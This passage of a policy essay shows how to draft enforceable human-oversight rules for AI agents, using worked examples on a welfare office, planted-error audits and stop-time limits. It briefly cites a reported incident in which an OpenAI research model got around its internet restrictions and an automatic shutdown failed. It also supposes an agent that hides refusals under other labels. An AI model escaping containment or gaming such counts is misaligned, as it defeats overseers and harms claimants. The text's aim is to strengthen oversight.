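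No treaty settles how much human control a weapon needs. Before a UN-backed conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference works by consensus, so any country could block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by a group that favours a treaty, says that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate"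 and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared overnight.

A treaty that only required human approval might achieve little, because an operator with seconds to judge a target from a machine's summary is no better placed than the welfare officer. Requiring a commander to set narrow limits and answer for what happens within them would probably protect more people. Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that if the weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, requiring a person would lead to more deaths. The objection is serious, but it relies on a comparison that outsiders can hardly check.

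### A test for keeping the person

The law should still require a person if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Would the decision cause a loss that an appeal couldn't reverse or would come too late to prevent?
2. Does the decision involve a choice of values that the legislature hasn't settled?
3. Could a single action cause a disaster too rare or too large for any measured result to show that the risk is acceptable?
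4. Has a trial shown that people catch errors that the system and its other safeguards miss?

If every answer is no, a limit on results, a responsible organisation and an appeal to a person should be enough. If the answer to the first or third question is yes, a person has to act before the harm occurs. If the answer to the second question is yes, an accountable official should set the criteria before use. If only the fourth answer is yes, the person should work under the conditions of the trial.

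Whoever fills the role needs enough information, time and authority to do the job. If the welfare office can't provide these for decisions to stop payments, the rule should let the agent recommend stopping a payment but not stop it.

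## Rewriting an oversight clause: a worked example

Suppose a legislature is about to pass this rule for the welfare office's benefit-claims agent:

> A qualified person shall exercise meaningful oversight of the system.

The clause, the office, and every threshold, count and deadline in the drafts below are invented for illustration. The office is smaller than the one in earlier sections to keep the arithmetic simple. Its agent proposes 100 refusals a day, or 22,000 in a year of 220 working days. Five officers review all of them before the letters go out, so they have about 20 minutes for each file.

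### What the clause leaves open

A court would have to settle the meaning of almost every word. "Qualified" could describe an experienced benefits officer or someone who has finished an online course. "Oversight" could mean approving each refusal or just being on hand to press a stop button, and the clause gives no test for whether it is "meaningful". "The system" might cover only the letters, or also the payments the agent changes. The clause also doesn't say who must appoint the person, so if nobody does, the office and the provider can blame each other.

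A drafter should first ask the legislators what they want the human overseer to provide. Suppose they want fewer wrongful refusals, a way to stop the agent when it malfunctions, and a hearing for people who lose money. No single measure covers all three, so the drafter prepares three versions of the clause.

| Illustrative requirement | Service draft | Oversight draft | Mixed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
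| At most 1 per cent of the refusals sent are wrongful | Yes | No | Yes |
| The office corrects 95 per cent of wrongful refusals within 10 working days of learning of them | Yes | No | Yes |
| No listed group's error rate is more than 1 percentage point above the overall rate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Officers catch at least 90 per cent of planted errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent halts within 60 seconds of a stop order | No | Yes | Yes |
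| At least 99 per cent of officers' overrides take effect before a letter goes out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refused claimants can appeal to a person who can change the result, and existing payments continue meanwhile | No | No | Yes |

The service draft doesn't require any officers, so the office could move all five to other work if the agent were good enough. The oversight draft requires officers who do their job well but sets no limit on how many people the office wrongly refuses. It includes a rule on overrides because an officer's decision has no effect if the agent has already queued the letter.

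### How a better agent can leave claimants worse off

If the agent gets a share *e* of its proposed refusals wrong, and officers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share that reaches claimants is

e × (1 − c)

Suppose the provider updates the agent and it makes far fewer mistakes, but the officers become less alert.

| | Wrong proposals a year | Share that officers catch | Wrongful refusals that reach people |
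|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 440 (2 per cent) | 90 per cent | 44 (0.2 per cent) |
| After the update | 110 (0.5 per cent) | 50 per cent | 55 (0.25 per cent) |

The agent now makes a quarter as many mistakes, but the office wrongly refuses 11 more people a year. The catch rate could plausibly fall, because officers relax as errors become rarer and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

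After the update, the office still easily meets the service draft's 1 per cent limit but fails the oversight draft. Suppose instead that a new type of housing claim led the agent to get 15 per cent of its proposals wrong, and officers caught 90 per cent of the errors. The office would pass the oversight draft, but the missed errors would affect 1.5 per cent of all proposals, which is over the service draft's limit.

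A fixed catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how many claimants the office harms. If an agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time, officers need to catch about half its mistakes to keep errors under 1 per cent. An agent that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time stays under that limit even if officers catch none of its mistakes.

But the catch rate shows how well the office would cope with a sudden fault. Suppose a bad update raises the agent's error rate to 10 per cent overnight. Officers would let through one wrongful refusal a day if they catch 90 per cent of errors, but five if they catch only half. The yearly error rate can't reveal that weakness before the fault, which is the main reason to prefer the mixed draft.

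### Testing the officers with planted errors

To measure the catch rate, the regulator adds 300 invented claims to the officers' work over the year, each with a refusal that is clearly wrong on the evidence in the file. The officers catch 276. Their rate is 276 ÷ 300, or 92 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 300) = 0.92 ± 0.03

The true rate could therefore plausibly be from 89 to 95 per cent. Whether the office complies depends on the rule's wording. If it refers to the measured rate, the office passes with 92 per cent. If the office has to show that its true rate is at least 90 per cent, catching 276 isn't enough, because officers who really catch 90 per cent would do at least that well about one time in seven.

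The mixed draft puts the burden of proof on the office but penalises it only when the evidence of a breach is strong. The table applies this rule to the planted errors and to a yearly sample of 1,000 real refusals that an independent officer re-examines. An office exactly at the legal limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of being placed in the "compliance" column, and the same maximum applies to the "breach" column.

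| Test | Shows compliance | Unclear: audit but no penalty | Shows breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 300 | 279 or more | 261 to 278 | 260 or fewer |
| Wrongful refusals in a sample of 1,000 | 4 or fewer | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

Under these terms, the office hasn't shown compliance, and it gets an audit. The auditor might find that four officers each caught 59 of their 60 planted errors while the fifth caught only 40, which also adds up to 276.

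If the draft set only a catch rate, an officer could meet it by rejecting every refusal the agent proposed. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that a higher detection rate may mean only that screeners raise the alarm more readily. The draft should therefore also limit the share of sound refusals that officers overturn, say to 5 per cent.

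### What airports have learned

Airports have for years tested security officers with planted threats. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The target was to add a picture to 2.9 per cent of bags, while the welfare office's 300 planted errors would make up about 1.4 per cent of its files.

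The researchers compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored better on the projected images did better in these tests. But the officers found only 79 per cent of the real items on average, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Some projected images look artificial, which may make them easier to spot.

If the welfare officers caught 92 per cent of planted errors but only 79 per cent of real ones, about 92 of the 440 wrong proposals would get through, not 35. The planted test would still show whether the officers were improving, but the regulator would need the sample of real refusals to know how many people the office had harmed.

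The airport study also suggests caution about judging individuals. It took roughly 100 images per officer to separate stronger from weaker officers with the minimum reliability that researchers recommend. They recommend a higher standard for decisions with consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took 214 images on average. The welfare officers see 60 each, so the office could use their results to offer extra training but shouldn't use them to dismiss anyone.

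Measuring detection can also replace rules about working conditions. The EU limits officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, officers screened for up to an hour, and their detection rate fell over the session only when they had to screen many images a minute. An airport with a reliable detection standard could choose its own session lengths. Under the oversight draft, the welfare office could likewise set its own breaks and caseloads.

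### The cost and ethics of planting errors

Reviewing 300 extra files takes about 100 hours, or 1.3 per cent of the five officers' working time. Writing convincing files takes longer, but many offices can share them. British aviation security has a model for this. *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025) lists the image collections the government has approved for use on screening equipment.

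Planting errors also means deceiving staff, and a mishandled test could harm the public. The regulator should use only invented claimants, and the office's software should remove each test file before any letter or payment instruction goes out. Officers should know that tests happen, but not when, and should get the result as soon as they decide, which is similar to how airport staff are tested.

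The tests may benefit officers as well as monitor them, because more frequent errors give officers a reason to keep looking. At an agent error rate of 0.5 per cent, the officers would see 110 real errors a year and 300 planted ones. They might come to regard every error as a test, so the office should also tell them which real errors they caught and missed.

### Writing "able to stop" as a number

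Oversight duties often require that someone be able to stop a system, without specifying a time limit. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system for the company's own research that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job.

Each job needs permission whenever it asks the model for more output, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Once the system marks a job as stopped, the next request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission step. If the control system breaks down, every job it covers loses permission. OpenAI's public services use a different set-up, so the figure doesn't prove that a welfare agent could stop as quickly, but it does show that a legislature can ask for a stopping time in seconds.

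A 60-second limit for stopping a run means little unless the rule specifies when the clock starts. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The company might have met a 60-second limit measured from the manual order, but it would have missed one measured from the alert by hours.

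Suppose the welfare agent takes 5,000 actions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. It would take about two more actions in 35 seconds and about 520 in two and a half hours.

The mixed draft therefore needs a second deadline, and a drafter could copy OpenAI's. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the process stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Under a rule like this, an officer who ignores the screen causes a delay instead of letting the fault continue. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

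The rule also has to define when a halt is complete. An agent that has stopped producing text may already have sent the bank an instruction to cancel 40 payments. For the welfare office, the clock should stop only when no more letters or payment changes can go out.

Finally, somebody has to test the control. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that customers who connect to its models in some ways can get alerts but no automatic stop, so an office shouldn't assume that its provider's safety system will stop the agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. An unannounced drill every three months would show whether the welfare office's button works.

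### Reports, audits and consequences

| Part of the clause | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The office reports its results every quarter, and the provider reports each change of model before it takes effect |
| What triggers an audit | An unclear result on either test, three wrongful refusals in one month's share of the sample, a failed stop drill or an unreported change of model |
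| What happens on breach | Officers decide claims without the agent until a new test shows compliance, and the office re-examines refusals since its last good result and pays what it owes |
| Small offices | An office with fewer than 1,000 refusals a year may use the fallback method below |
| Review | The figures expire after two years |

An office exactly at the 1 per cent limit would set off the monthly trigger about one month in twenty.

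The office shouldn't choose the auditor. The auditor will need records of individual decisions, because monthly averages wouldn't show why the agent refused a particular claim. *Article 14 at runtime*, a practitioner's EU forum post that also promotes a software tool, argues that an agent's log should link each important action to the decision to allow it and the reason, and reveal any tampering.

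#### A fallback for small offices

A town office with two officers and 500 refusals a year can't sensibly use these tests, because the 300 planted errors would make up more than a third of the files its officers saw. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about how to comply could discourage small businesses in particular from using AI.

The European Commission's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015), which covers airport security, offers a precedent for a choice of checks. Whoever checks an approved supplier of goods to an airport can visit the supplier's premises every two years. If the national security programme lets the airport's own representative do this, the representative can instead check deliveries unpredictably, either at least once every three months or on 20 per cent of them.

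The welfare clause could let a small office follow a set method, in which an officer opens the original records and writes down a decision before seeing the agent's. The regulator would then check one refusal in five at unpredictable times. If those 100 checks found no errors, that would show only that the error rate was below about 3 per cent, so the fallback also has to prescribe a method. To stop a large organisation from splitting itself into small offices, the 1,000-refusal limit should apply to all the offices under its control together.

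#### A review date that both sides want to meet

When the figures expire after two years, the draft should apply the small-office method to everyone until the legislature sets new ones. Large offices would then have to pay officers to decide every proposed refusal from the original records, so they would have a good reason to want the review finished on time. If the figures lapsed with nothing in their place, an organisation that disliked them could benefit from delaying the review.

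### How a firm's lawyer would attack the draft

A lawyer for the office would first dispute the meaning of "wrongful". If a claimant forgot to send a payslip that the office could have found in the tax records, the lawyer would argue that the refusal was correct given what was in the file. The repaired clause therefore counts a refusal as wrongful if the claimant was entitled according to facts that the office held or could have found in records it was allowed to search.

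The agent could just as easily avoid recording a "refusal" by marking doubtful claims as "withdrawn" or leaving them "awaiting documents" indefinitely. The clause should therefore count any claim that ends without payment, or has no decision after 30 days, as a refusal.

The lawyer might also advise the office to require a manager's confirmation for every stop order, so that the 60 seconds start only when the manager agrees. To prevent this, the clause should let any officer on duty give the order and count the 60 seconds from when that officer presses the button.

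One fair complaint from the lawyer would be that the regulator writes the planted errors and could make them harder until every office failed. It might even do so with good intentions. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent, because the scores then no longer distinguish good officers from excellent ones. A regulator that followed this advice would keep pushing officers back below the legal threshold of 90 per cent. The regulator should instead try out new cases on officers elsewhere and keep the overall difficulty the same from year to year.

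### How a claimant would attack it

A claimant would ask about the refusals that nobody re-examined. If the yearly sample of 1,000 contains three wrongful refusals, the office passes and corrects those three. At the same rate, all 22,000 refusals would include about 66 wrongful ones, leaving about 63 uncorrected. The clause should require the office to search all its refusals for the fault behind each error in the sample.

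The correction deadline also gives the office a reason not to look for mistakes, because the ten days start only when it learns of one. A deadline of 60 days from the refusal would remove that reason.

The claimant might then ask which errors the officers had caught. A score of 276 could mean they spotted all 200 missing payslips but only 76 of 100 outdated tax records. Someone who has just lost a job would care about the tax records. The clause should therefore set a minimum for each common kind of error, such as 80 per cent, as well as the overall 90 per cent.

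The right to appeal is also weak, because the person hearing the appeal could sign the agent's decision without reading it, just as the original officer could. The repaired clause gives the appeal to someone who hasn't handled the case, requires that person to speak to the claimant if asked, and adds failed appeals to the sample that the independent officer re-examines.

Claimants also need to know that there is something to appeal. Zhu and Cai point out that people affected by an agent may have had no part in delegating authority to it or operating it, so they need their own ways to be notified, challenge decisions and get a remedy. The office should have to accept appeals by phone and on paper. Each refusal letter should list the facts and records behind the decision so that the claimant can spot an outdated salary.
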